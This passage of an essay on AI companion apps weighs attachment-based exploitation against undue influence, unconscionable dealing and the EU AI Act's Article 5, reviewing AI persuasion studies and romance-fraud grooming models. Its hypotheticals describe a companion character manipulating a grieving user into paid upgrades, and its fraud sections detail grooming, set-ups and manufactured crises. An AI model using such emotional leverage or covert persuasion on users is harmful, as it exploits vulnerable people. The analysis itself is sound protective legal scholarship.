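*AI Agents are not ready* raises a different objection, that agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, assumes one agent and one principal. An AI agent's behaviour depends on the company that trained the model, the business that runs it, the app developer, the suppliers of its tools and the user. Loyalty also requires judgement and self-protective motives that an AI agent does not have. Marks avoids the problem of loyalty by placing the duty on the deployer. Divided control is a problem for general-purpose agents, but less so for a companion app whose deployer sets the persona and the prices.

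Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) likewise proposes a duty of loyalty for developers and deployers of consumer AI agents, particularly in areas like finance and health care. Marks thinks American courts could start without new legislation, because they have long looked at the facts to decide whether an unfamiliar relationship is fiduciary.

### What users trust AI systems with

People can trust an AI system with their secrets, turn to it for comfort, or follow its advice. Only some of these forms of trust give the system power over their decisions. Huntington reports that some people are more open with an AI companion than with another person, but people also tell secrets to strangers on trains without taking the strangers' advice.

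Suppose a woman has written in a diary app every night for six years. The app stores her entries and never replies. It holds more confidential information about her than any friend does, but she has no confidential relationship with the company in the legal sense, because nothing in the app guides her decisions. The company could still wrong her by selling her entries, which would breach her confidence, or by demanding £500 for their return, which would be closer to a ransom than to an abuse of influence.

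Then an update allows the diary to answer. She starts asking it whether to leave her job, and after a few months she makes no serious decision without it. There is now a good case for a confidential relationship, although the product has kept its name and place in the app store.

A medical chatbot gives advice from the start. Courts automatically presume that doctors have influence over their patients, but Marks warns that "a doctor bot is not a doctor" and that users may reasonably expect less of it. A patient would therefore have to prove that he relied on the chatbot, which should be easy if he changed his medication on its advice. The deployer would abuse that trust if it let a drug company pay for recommendations. *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) describes a study of undisclosed adverts in chatbot replies, in which many participants said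 the AI had affected their decisions.

The patient may feel no affection for the chatbot. He could still have a confidential relationship, and the deployer could abuse it without exploitative relational influence, which works through attachment.

A user may be deeply attached to an AI romantic companion without relying on its advice about, say, his mortgage. Under English law, a confidential relationship does not require him to treat it as an adviser, since Lord Nicholls accepted that dependence can be enough. But the dependence has to bear on the decision in dispute. It plausibly does when a user pays to keep the character. If he sold his house and invested the money in something the character had mentioned, a court would want evidence that he also took its guidance on money.

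### What the persuasion experiments measured

The best evidence that AI systems can change what people think and do comes from experiments on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy on a 100-point scale, before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human who argued for it. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

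The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the share donated by 6.6 percentage points relative to the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3.

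Trust does not seem to explain the AI's advantage. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters they had coached. They also did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or a machine, so the results cannot show how trust in an AI affects what people do. Every conversation was between strangers, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages within existing relationships can be unusually effective.

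Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, the researchers could no longer detect an effect after about four and a half months.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested influence over a longer period. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these also had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. These shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

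The small covert effect casts doubt on the assumption that regular use alone gives a chatbot power. But the subject may have come up rarely, so some participants may have seen few of the arguments. Neither experiment measured influence through attachment. That would require comparing attached users with unattached ones, or having the AI use the bond to get something.

Views on economic policy are also a poor proxy for the widower's decision to buy an upgrade at midnight. He can disagree with the character about taxes and still talk to it the next evening, but if he refuses to pay, he risks losing its memory of his wife. Attachment probably gives a deployer the most power over decisions about the relationship itself, such as whether to pay, stay or log off, and may give very little over anything else.

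Other studies deal more directly with decisions about money or influence through a relationship. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans and let some of them discuss inflation with an AI assistant for up to five minutes. The assistant generally recommended spending less, and its advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending. Prada (2026), in *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds*, describes a simulation of romance-baiting, in which a scammer builds a relationship with the victim and then leads them into a fake investment. Participants trusted the chatbot more than the human operator and were more likely to do what it asked. Of these results, this is the closest to influence through attachment, but romance scams depend on deceiving the victim, unlike openly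 artificial companions.

People may also give way to an AI without trusting it, so a court could be wrong to treat compliance as proof of trust. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model argued with participants about questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person. Those who believed it was an AI argued back less and were more easily persuaded, because they saw little point in trying to persuade a machine.

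Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence of comparable persuasion outside research settings. That is a serious objection to forecasts about elections, since a campaign must first get voters to sit through the conversation. Companion apps have less trouble getting people to talk because attached users come back every day. Knox and colleagues suggest that adapting to a user's personality may increase a companion's influence, though they also complain that there is little systematic research on the harms.

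A direct test would be to give people warm or cold versions of a model for a month, as Kirk and colleagues did, and then have every version make the same costly request. If users of the warm versions agreed more often, and the most attached users agreed most often, that would be good evidence for the third step of the argument.

### The domineering man and his humble friend

A person can trust and love someone who has no power over them. In Re Brocklehurst's Estate (1978), Sir Philip Brocklehurst, an elderly and autocratic landowner, gave a 99-year lease of the shooting rights on his estate to a friend who owned a local garage. The estate challenged the gift after his death, but a majority of the Court of Appeal upheld it. Sir Philip was the dominant one in the friendship, and the majority saw the gift as the spontaneous act of a man used to getting his own way.

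A later case in the Estates Gazette had a similar result. An ageing man had looked to the recipient of his gift for support during a very stressful period. He had taken no independent legal advice, and doctors had found signs of memory failure. The judge still dismissed his claim, because he had remained strong-willed and obstinate while the recipient was gentle. The New Law Journal reports another failed claim, over transactions by a Mr Hogg that involved his main carer. He trusted her, but the judge noted that her own position was insecure.

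A companion character resembles the humble friend. It agrees, flatters and apologises, and its position is even less secure than the carer's because the user can delete it whenever he likes. But that power gives little protection to a user who cannot bear to use it. In *In re Craig decd* (1971), the court found that a paid secretary-companion had unduly influenced her elderly employer, even though he had the right to dismiss her.

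A deployer has power over the user even when its character is humble. Unlike Sir Philip's friend, who could not threaten to take anything away from him, the deployer controls the price and the character's memory and continued existence. It can change any of these while the character goes on agreeing with everything the user says.

Suppose a rich and domineering man spends £20,000 on a companion he designed himself, and switches it off for weeks when it bores him. Brocklehurst suggests that he has no confidential relationship with anyone, however much he spends. The widower spends far less, but he fears something the deployer really can do. To distinguish the two, a court would have to ask how freely each could refuse. It could look at whether each man had ever turned down an offer from the character, let his subscription lapse, or gone a week without opening the app.

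## Which vulnerabilities count, and whether attachment is one

The widower's fear of losing his character is a form of susceptibility, the general name for features of a person or their situation that make them easier to influence. Susceptibility can come from three places:

- Lasting susceptibility belongs to the person for years, as with dementia or an intellectual disability.
- Situational susceptibility comes from circumstances that may pass, such as bereavement, isolation or exhaustion.
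- Relational susceptibility comes from the relationship itself, as when someone becomes infatuated with another person or dependent on them.

The widower was already grieving when he downloaded the app, but he began to fear that the character would forget his wife only after he had told it about her. DiPaola and Calo, in *Socio-Digital Vulnerability*, hold that it is wrong both to take advantage of vulnerable people and to make people vulnerable for that purpose. Someone who sells overpriced insurance to people with dementia does only the first, while a romance fraudster usually does both. A companion app's deployer may fall between these cases if it unintentionally makes users dependent and later finds that dependent users pay more.

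California's elder abuse statute counts isolation and dependency as sources of vulnerability. Love is less obviously a vulnerability, since most people hope to experience it.

### Louth v Diprose

In 1992, the High Court of Australia considered whether attachment counts as a vulnerability. Australian Contract Law's *Louth v Diprose* gives the facts and extracts from the judgments. Louis Diprose, a solicitor in Tasmania whose second marriage was ending, met Carol Louth at a party in 1981 and fell in love with her. He wrote her love poems and proposed. She turned him down and moved to Adelaide, and he followed her there, though she told him she wanted no commitment. They slept together twice in seven years. He bought her jewellery, a television and a washing machine, and paid some of her bills.

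Louth rented a house cheaply from her brother-in-law, whose marriage broke up in 1984. He suggested she put her name on a housing list, because she couldn't assume she would live there forever. She told Diprose she was under pressure to leave and would kill herself if she had to. In May 1985 Diprose bought the house for $58,000 and, because she insisted, put it in her name. They fell out three years later, and she refused to give it back.

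The trial judge, Chief Justice King, found that Diprose was emotionally dependent on Louth, that Louth knew this, and that she had "manufactured an atmosphere of crisis" to get the house. He ruled for Diprose. A majority of the state appeal court agreed, as did six of the seven High Court judges. But three of those six mainly declined to disturb findings that depended on how Louth and Diprose had come across as witnesses, so the vote supports King's view of the relationship less strongly than it appears to.

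All these judges treated the case as unconscionable dealing, which means knowingly taking advantage of someone's special disadvantage. The disadvantage must have been evident to the stronger party. By contrast, a court can presume undue influence from a relationship of trust even if the recipient acted honestly, as Miss Skinner did.

The judges differed on who then had the burden of proof. Justice Deane thought the stronger party had to show that the transaction was fair, just and reasonable. Justice Brennan thought the claimant still had to prove that exploitation had produced the gift, though slight evidence might be enough for a court to infer it.

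Unconscionable dealing requires knowledge, so it is closer to the ordinary meaning of exploitation than the presumption of undue influence is. That requirement also makes it hard to apply to a model whose conduct nobody chose, a difficulty it shares with the wrongdoing view.

Diprose knew that Louth did not love him, and as a solicitor he knew what putting the house in her name meant. This knowledge did not protect him, and knowing that a companion app's character is software may likewise not protect a user who is afraid of losing it.

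However, Deane said that Diprose's disability "arose not merely from the respondent's infatuation" but also from the false crisis, which Louth had largely created. A character that falsely told a user it was about to be deleted would create a similar crisis. If the deployer really did plan to delete the character, the user might be just as frightened, but *Louth v Diprose* would be much weaker authority for helping him.

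### Doubts about the findings

Justice Toohey, who dissented, did not think the evidence showed that Louth had invented a crisis. She had never misled Diprose about her feelings. Buying the house was his idea, and he had plenty of time to think about it. Toohey accepted that Diprose was emotionally involved with her, but not that he was emotionally dependent in any sense that mattered legally.

Grossi (2018), in *Love as a Disadvantage in Law*, adds two facts that support him. On the day the sale went through, Diprose wrote to congratulate Louth on being the proud owner of the house, and he did not list the house among his assets when he made a will the next year. Grossi also notes that the facts would support a case of stalking and harassment. She cites Lisa Sarmas, who argued that King relied on a stereotype of women as either manipulative or manipulated.

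If the critics are right, the judges may have been wrong about which of the two was vulnerable. Louth was short of money and raising two children, and a man she had rejected had followed her to another city. Strong feelings do not show who has power in a relationship, because an infatuated person can be the one applying pressure. This criticism weakens the decision more than it weakens the comparison with companion apps, because the apps' deployers invite the devotion that Louth tried to discourage.

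Grossi complains more broadly that the court treated love as an affliction and assumed that people should make economic decisions out of self-interest. She sees nothing irrational in spending money to win or express love, as people have always done. Her objection is fair when applied to some of King's language, such as calling Diprose's devotion "quite pathetic", but less fair to Deane, who expressly distinguished the case from one in which a man in love merely makes an imprudent gift.

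Later courts have moved towards Grossi's view. In Xu v Lin (2005), a man of 57 transferred his house to a sex worker he had been seeing for years and never asked for the price. She had written that she wanted to marry him. The judge found that she did not mean it and that writing it was "part of the service she provided". He let the transfer stand because the man did not depend on her and the two had dealt with each other as commercial equals.

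A deployer could make this argument too, since its users pay for expressions of affection and receive them. But Mr Xu had a lawyer acting for him when he transferred the house. It is also hard to call a deployer and its user equals when the deployer has a year of the user's confidences and can change the character overnight.

In MacKintosh v Johnson (2013), a 73-year-old man paid $480,000 for a house for a younger woman. He argued that loneliness, infatuation and recent heart surgery had weakened his judgement. The trial judge agreed, but the appeal court did not. He could afford the gift and was not emotionally dependent on her, and the court required "something more than mere infatuation".

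Emotional dependence can count as a vulnerability without romance or a false crisis. In the High Court of Australia's *Bridgewater v Leahy* (1998), a farmer in his eighties sold land worth almost $700,000 to a nephew who worked it with him, and forgave all but $150,000 of the price. His wife and daughters challenged the arrangement after his death. The claim of undue influence failed, but three of the five judges found that his emotional dependence on the nephew was a special disadvantage. They set aside the forgiveness of the debt, subject to an allowance for the nephew, and held that passively accepting such a benefit could be unconscionable.

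*Bridgewater* is therefore more useful than *Louth* against a company that kept accepting money from a user it knew was dependent, but did not stage a crisis. However, it is a weaker precedent, because two judges dissented and the farmer had long wanted his nephew to have the land.

The cases suggest that attachment becomes a disadvantage only when a person depends on someone so heavily that they stop protecting their own interests. In *Louth*, Chief Justice Mason thought that only such dependence could explain the purchase of the house.

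### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act takes a different approach to vulnerability. Article 5 bans certain uses of AI, and two of the bans concern influence.

| Element | Article 5(1)(a): manipulation | Article 5(1)(b): exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it | The same |
| Means | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
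| Effect on behaviour | The objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision, which leads to a decision the person would not otherwise have made | The objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour |
| Harm | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely, to that person, another person or a group | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely, to that person or another person |

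A regulator has to establish every element and a plausible causal link between them. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that point (b) does not mention informed decisions because the people it protects already have a reduced capacity to make them.

Neither prohibition requires intent. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's first proposal covered only systems meant to change behaviour, and lawmakers later added those that merely have that effect. Under the Commission's guidelines, this includes techniques that a model learns in training, such as from human feedback, without anyone intending it. The guidelines exempt "merely incidental" manipulation if the company has taken suitable precautions. Article 5(1)(a) can therefore apply even when nobody intended a model's exploitative conduct,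 while unconscionable dealing cannot easily do so.

Loneliness is not on the list in point (b). The European Commission treats the three categories as closed. It reasons that anyone can be lonely, so loneliness is not a specific social or economic situation, although exploiting it may fall under point (a).

Attachment is not on the list either, but it can matter when the user is a child, because age is a listed vulnerability. The Commission describes children as especially prone to becoming attached to AI systems and gives the example of a system that simulates emotions and fosters an unhealthy attachment in them.

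Although the widower is 71, point (b) probably does not protect him if his mind is sharp and his weakness is grief. The Commission requires the susceptibility to result from belonging to the listed group, and for older people it mainly has cognitive decline in mind. It mentions the isolation of many older people only as something that can make manipulation worse.

He would have to rely on point (a). The Commission's example of what it covers is a companion app that uses emotional cues to make users dependent, encourages addiction-like behaviour and may lead to suicide. Its example of what point (a) does not cover is an app with human-like features that make it more engaging but are unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency.

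A single inexpensive midnight upgrade would probably not amount to significant harm. An £8,000 lifetime package might, particularly for a man with limited savings. The Commission would also consider cumulative effects, so a year of small purchases could matter more than any one of them. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the threshold is high and partly subjective.

The law is in force, but its meaning is not settled. The prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator. Companies that break them face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* states that the guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the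 law means.

Further bans took effect on 2 December 2026, but they concern sexual images made without consent and child abuse material (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). A proposal from November 2026 may matter more for attached users. It would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices and add nearly twenty specific duties for digital businesses (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The existing directive does not require significant harm, so it may already allow complaints about smaller sums. Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on the proposal.

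### Vulnerabilities that arise in use

*The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* (Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys, 2027) argues that no list of vulnerabilities drawn up in advance can cover what happens to companion users. The law protects people by group, capacity or context, and each approach requires lawmakers to know about the vulnerability beforehand. But companion apps can create vulnerabilities that did not exist when the user signed up. A user may start putting the character's supposed needs before his own, or come to depend on a relationship that the company can alter, end or make more expensive.

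DiPaola and Calo describe a case in which protecting a listed group hurt people outside it. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority acted against Replika, largely out of concern for children. The company apparently responded by ending erotic conversation for everyone. Adults who had formed romantic attachments were so distressed that the company posted suicide prevention information. Nobody had classed these adults as vulnerable, and their vulnerability came from using the product.

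This criticism of point (b) is convincing, but it applies less to point (a), which does not depend on a list of vulnerable groups. Teo and colleagues object that point (a) focuses on decisions, whereas companion apps may do harm gradually, through the relationship. The Commission accepts that psychological harm can build up over time but offers little help in measuring it.

Legislators could also define a vulnerability by its cause rather than by who has it. A rule against exploiting dependence that the system itself caused would protect the widower whatever his age. But it would be harder to comply with. A company can check a user's age when he signs up, but it can tell whether he has become dependent only by watching his behaviour, which may mean analysing intimate conversations. Such monitoring would protect users, but the company would also learn from it which users it could exploit.

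### Who becomes attached, and who is harmed

There is some evidence that the product creates the vulnerability. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to warm or cold models, so differences in personality or loneliness cannot easily explain why people were sadder to part with the warm ones.

In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial that randomly assigned 981 people to a text chatbot or one of two voice versions, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. How much people chose to use the chatbot predicted their outcomes better than the version they received. Heavier users were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, and people who trusted it more also tended to be more dependent. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so people who were already lonely may have used the chatbot more.

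Zhang and colleagues' year-long survey of Character.AI users has the same weakness. None of these studies measured exploitation, which would require a record of what someone gained from the user's dependence.

Research on romance fraud comes closer, because the victims lost something to a person who set out to take it. Grossi reports that victims in Australia are typically between 45 and 55 and that men and women are equally susceptible, although men lose 60% of the money. She also cites the psychologist Monica Whitty, who found that isolation and loneliness contribute but that people who believe in true love are the most vulnerable.

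In 2018, Whitty compared victims with people who had never fallen for a mass-marketing scam. The victims tended to be middle-aged, well-educated women, and they scored higher on impulsiveness. The Australian evidence instead points to equal risk for men and women, perhaps because the samples differed. Neither suggests that the typical victim is very old or cognitively impaired.

These traits would make a poor legal test, because millions of people are impulsive, trusting or romantic and most of them are never exploited. The traits also may not predict who is vulnerable to companion apps, since a victim's belief in true love helps a fraudster who is pretending to be human but may do less for a product that is openly artificial. Still, the studies show that a regulator who looked only for age, disability and poverty would miss many people at risk.

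### Whether to drop vulnerability from the test

*Undoing Undue Influence* (Boyle, 2023) proposes removing vulnerability from the American doctrine, so that courts would no longer examine the state of mind of the person under influence. Judges bring their own views into decisions about how weak someone's mind was, and Boyle argues that this subjectivity has made the doctrine less useful for decades.

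*Louth v Diprose* illustrates the problem. King and Toohey considered the same poems, gifts and conversations, but King concluded that Diprose was emotionally dependent, while Toohey concluded that Diprose, a solicitor, knew what he was doing. A test based on conduct would also suit AI systems, because a chat log records what the character wrote much more reliably than what the user felt.

The obvious objection to dropping the vulnerability requirement is that the doctrine would then cover ordinary persuasion. In the California court's example of the dress bought on impulse, a judge who could not consider the customer's state could look only at the saleswoman's tactics, and might struggle to explain why the same tactics were acceptable in a shop but not at the bedside of a dying man.

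This reply is strong, but it doesn't defeat every version of Boyle's idea. English courts already undo transactions obtained by overt pressure without requiring the victim to have any special weakness, because threats and coercion are improper whoever receives them. Expressions of affection are different because the same words may be harmless to one person and overwhelming to another.

Suppose a companion app sends two users the same message at midnight, in which the character says it is scared of forgetting them and offers an upgrade. One user is the widower. The other installed the app that afternoon out of curiosity, and he deletes it when he reads the message. Exploitative relational influence requires influence gained through attachment, so the message to the new user doesn't qualify, because he isn't attached to the character. A test based only on the message would treat the two cases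 alike.

A court or auditor could still take Boyle's concern seriously by relying less on impressions of the user's mind and more on the user's actions. The widower's record might show that he had postponed the visit to his daughter, tried to cancel but returned within the hour, or paid each time the character mentioned forgetting. A deployer that could see this pattern and kept sending the message would have the kind of knowledge that counted against Louth.

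## How romance fraudsters build and use affection

The judges in *Louth v Diprose* had to reconstruct seven years of one relationship from the evidence of two people who had fallen out. Romance fraud researchers also study relationships after they have ended, but they can compare many of them, and they know that in each one somebody was after money from the beginning. Romance fraud is the clearest example of exploitative relational influence. If fraudsters build and use affection in a recognisable way, a test for AI systems could look for the same conduct.

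### Stage models of the fraud

Most researchers describe romance fraud as a series of stages, and the best-known series comes from the psychologist Monica Whitty. Whitty (2013), in *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model*, interviewed 20 people who had believed in a fake online relationship. Sixteen had lost money, in amounts from £300 to £240,000. The other four had lost none but still thought of themselves as victims. Her model has seven stages:

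1. The victim hopes to find an ideal partner.
2. The fraudster presents a profile that seems to fit.
3. The fraudster grooms the victim, which means building trust and affection in order to use them later.
4. In the "sting", the fraudster asks for money.
5. More requests follow, often with new crises to justify them.
6. In a few cases, when the money has run out, the fraudster persuades the victim to perform sexual acts on a webcam.
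7. The victim falls for the same fraudster again, or for another one.

All 20 went through grooming, and Whitty thinks this stage determined who would pay. One man left a fraudster who asked for money after two weeks. His interview showed that he still believed in a second fraudster, who had waited more than a year before asking. He knew that such frauds existed, but the long wait had convinced him that this relationship was genuine.

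Whitty explains why victims keep paying by using the idea of the near win, from gambling research. Three lemons and an orange on a slot machine pay nothing, but the gambler feels close to winning and plays again. In romance fraud, the prize is usually the first meeting. The victim pays for a flight, and then the fraudster claims to have had an accident on the way to the airport and to need money for the hospital. One woman, Pam, sent money, put on her best clothes the next day and took a taxi to the airport, but nobody arrived.

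The near win is a plausible explanation, but 20 interviews cannot distinguish it from the sunk-cost effect, which Whitty also mentions. People who have already spent a lot may pay again so that their earlier payments aren't wasted. Either explanation would predict another payment after a cancelled visit.

Many of the victims Whitty interviewed asked for proof, which counts against the view that victims simply follow their feelings and ignore the facts. The fraudsters sent them boarding passes and official-looking letters. When one woman wondered why an American general would fly with a Nigerian airline, the fraudster added a Nigerian ambassador to the story. Whitty concludes that victims worked hard to explain away whatever did not fit the relationship they wanted.

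Whitty (2015), in *Anatomy of the Online Dating Romance Scam*, reduced the seven stages to five: profile, grooming, sting, sexual abuse and revelation. Besides interviews with 20 people, she used 200 posts from a support website and a two-hour interview with an officer from Britain's Serious Organised Crime Agency who had spent four years on these cases. The 20 interviewees match those in the earlier paper in age, sex and losses, so the two models are not independent.

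The later paper describes the sting in more detail and gives four forms it could take. Most often, fraudsters made small requests that led up to a crisis. Some began with the crisis. Others asked for a large sum and settled for less when the victim refused. A few never invented a crisis and kept asking for small amounts, sometimes for a couple of years.

*Love as Bait* (Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan, 2025) compares ten earlier models of romance fraud, including Whitty's, and adds details from 40 other studies. It presents the result as a crime script, a format criminologists use to divide an offence into scenes and list the ways an offender can get through each one. The script has nine scenes, from the fraudster's preparations to what happens after the victim stops paying.

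The fullest insider evidence comes from *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 145 people from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Of the 145, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The compounds run romance-baiting scams, which end in a fake investment. Gressel and colleagues divide the work into three phases: Hook (finding and screening targets), Line (building trust) and Sinker (taking the money).

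| Part of the fraud | Whitty, seven stages | Whitty, five stages | Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan, nine scenes | Gressel and colleagues, three phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation and first contact | Hope of an ideal partner; ideal profile | Profile | Setup; Hunt; Hook | Hook |
| Move to private messages | Part of grooming | Part of grooming | Shift | End of Hook |
| Building affection | Grooming | Grooming | Grooming | Line |
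| Taking money | Sting; continuation | Sting | Sting; Payout | Sinker |
| Getting more when money runs out | Sexual abuse | Sexual abuse | Squeeze, which includes blackmail and threats | No separate phase |
| Ending and return | Re-victimisation | Revelation, sometimes with a second wave | Aftermath | No separate phase |

In all four models, the fraudster builds affection before asking for money. Many of the differences between the models come from whether the researchers focused on victims or offenders. Whitty's longer model begins with the victim's hopes because she interviewed victims, while the crime script begins with the fraudster's preparations because it is meant to describe offenders.

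The models differ more seriously over whether the stages come in a fixed order. Whitty presents a sequence, although she noticed that fraudsters went back to grooming when a victim refused to pay. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan build such returns into the script and stress that fraudsters skip, repeat and combine scenes. This makes it risky to predict the next step from the current one. The return to grooming is still informative, because it shows that fraudsters respond to a refusal by giving more affection, or withdrawing it, until the victim agrees.

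Interviews with insiders reveal how the work was divided, which victims could not have known. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on Hook and Line. Once workers had won a target's trust, the rules required them to pass the target to a senior colleague, who took the money. The person who writes the loving messages may be a captive who works under threat of violence and gains little from them. An organisation can exploit a victim by having one person pretend to love them and another profit from it, and it could give the first job to a machine.

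### Where the evidence comes from

The evidence for the stage models is narrow. *What do we know about online romance fraud studies?* (Lazarus, Whittaker and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the 26 empirical studies from 2000 to 2021 that met its standards. Whitty was an author of nine. Of the eight studies of offenders, five relied on material such as fake profiles and song lyrics, and only three, all in Ghana, gathered data directly from people. Almost all the victims in the studies lived in rich Western countries.

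None of the ten models that Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan compared drew directly on offenders, and nobody has yet tested the two researchers' own script against court files or new cases. Gressel and colleagues fill part of this gap by interviewing people who had escaped from fraud compounds. However, they studied one type of fraud in one region, and people who escaped may see the methods differently from the people who ran the compounds. For safety, the interviewers took notes instead of recording.

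Hindsight may also distort victims' accounts. They know how the relationship ended, so an affectionate message that meant little to them at the time may look like a tactic afterwards. *The Language of Romance Crimes* (Carter, 2024) cites an estimate that only 15% of fraud victims in England and Wales report the crime, so the people in these studies may have lost more than other victims, or been less ashamed.

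These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The finding that a period of affection comes before requests for money is secure, because victims, police and insiders all describe it. The exact number of stages and how often each tactic occurs remain uncertain.

### Inside the grooming stage

Scammers begin grooming by selecting targets. According to Gressel and colleagues, they look for people who have money and are open to manipulation because they are lonely, eager to connect or slow to doubt. A Malaysian trafficking survivor said that workers had to find out a target's job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations. The team then decided whether to continue, and workers dropped people who had little money, answered rarely or kept raising doubts.

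This screening complicates research on victims' traits. If victims turn out to be lonelier than other people, this may be partly because loneliness makes people easier to deceive and partly because fraudsters stopped writing to everyone else. In a claim of unconscionable dealing, a court has to ask whether the stronger party knew of the other's weakness. That question is hard to answer in many cases, but the screening settles it here because these organisations collect that information on purpose.

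The fraudster also uses the same answers to pose as the person the victim wants. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan describe fraudsters revising their invented life stories as they learn more, so that their hobbies, values and past sorrows match the victim's. Fiona, one of the women Whitty interviewed, told her fraudster she wanted to live in France. He asked how much money she had, said he would like to marry her, and offered to put in the same amount so that they could move there together. About a month after they met, having never asked her for anything, he wrote to her in a panic, and she sent more than £90,000 over a weekend.

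Frequent contact turns the relationship into a habit. The fraudsters in Whitty's studies sent a poem or a greeting each morning and chatted for hours each night. A woman called Judy said she lived for the morning email and worried whenever there was a gap. Her children were used to seeing her absorbed in the computer. Victims also reread the messages, which kept the fraudster in their thoughts when he was not writing.

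By then, many victims were fully attached. Some who had mortgaged their homes to pay told Whitty that they minded losing the relationship more than losing the money. One woman went looking for the stranger whose photograph the fraudster had stolen. The attachment could also last after the victim learned of the fraud. Some fraudsters confessed, claimed to have fallen in love along the way, and soon asked for money again.

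Early on, the fraudster usually suggests leaving the dating site for email or a messaging app. This takes the conversation away from the site's moderators and its button for reporting suspicious profiles. Most couples who meet online also do this, and fraudsters present it as a step towards intimacy.

Fraudsters often start with small requests, such as perfume or a phone. Whitty interprets these as a test of whether the victim is ready to give. Salespeople also start with small requests, a method known as the foot-in-the-door technique. Someone who has agreed to a small favour is more likely to agree to a larger one, partly to stay consistent. In a romance, the first gift is also a sign of commitment, so refusing the next request can feel like withdrawing that commitment.

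A manufactured crisis, such as a sick child or an unpaid hospital bill, works differently, by giving the victim a decent reason to help and very little time to check. One woman had an hour and a half to find £2,500 for "diplomatic seals" on a parcel. She ran to the bank for an overdraft, went home for her identity papers, and paid within the hour. Several of the signs of over-persuasion in *Odorizzi* are present here, including insistence on finishing at once and warnings about delay. But the crisis came after weeks or months in which there may have been none of those signs.

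Fraudsters sometimes bring in extra characters, such as a doctor or a lawyer, to confirm the story. Victims can become fond of these characters too. One victim, Jane, told Whitty that she still missed her friendship with one of these characters, a "diplomat", and that their closeness was one reason she had kept helping her supposed lover.

### Requests that cause no alarm

Unlike interviews, which rely on victims' memories, the messages show what fraudsters wrote. Carter analysed 71 extracts from 30 cases, most of which the victims had given her. One victim and fraudster exchanged more than 14,000 messages in six months, and another pair exchanged more than 88,000 in eleven.

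Carter's main finding is that fraudsters prepare for a request long before they make it, which she calls a "set-up". The fraudster mentions something in passing, when it seems natural, and later relies on it as an established fact. For example, a man calling himself James wrote early on that he was new to internet dating and thought it better to keep to email until they met. The remark made him sound cautious and harmless. It also meant he already had an excuse to delay if anyone suggested meeting.

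Other set-ups concern what a good partner does. Peter wanted someone who would "walk through fire" for him and promised to do the same for her. Stuart praised a woman's kindness and told her what he expected of the person he loved. Few people would object to such remarks in a new romance, but a woman who has accepted the compliment may later feel she has to live up to it, and refusing to help then looks unloving.

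Fraudsters introduce secrecy in the same indirect way. A man calling himself Dan told a woman called Peggy that he had not mentioned a work contract to his mother and sister, in case they made demands on him. Without asking her to keep anything secret, he suggested that sensible people keep money matters from their families, and he flattered her by confiding in her.

Dan's messages to Peggy also show how a fraudster can prepare someone for a request before making it. He suggested that they had both worked hard and become wealthy. When she questioned the word "wealth", he changed the subject to how little anyone needs and said he would give up everything money could buy for what it could not buy. Peggy agreed that having money without love was bad news. Twenty-seven days later, he asked her for money. When she refused, he accused her of valuing money above love and threatened her.

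Once the relationship is established, a fraudster can treat ordinary caution as an insult. In one exchange, a woman declined to share her new bank details, saying she did not give them out. The fraudster replied that he was her husband, asked whether he looked like a stranger, and said her doubts worried him. He gave no good reason for needing the details and instead made her refusal about whether she trusted him.

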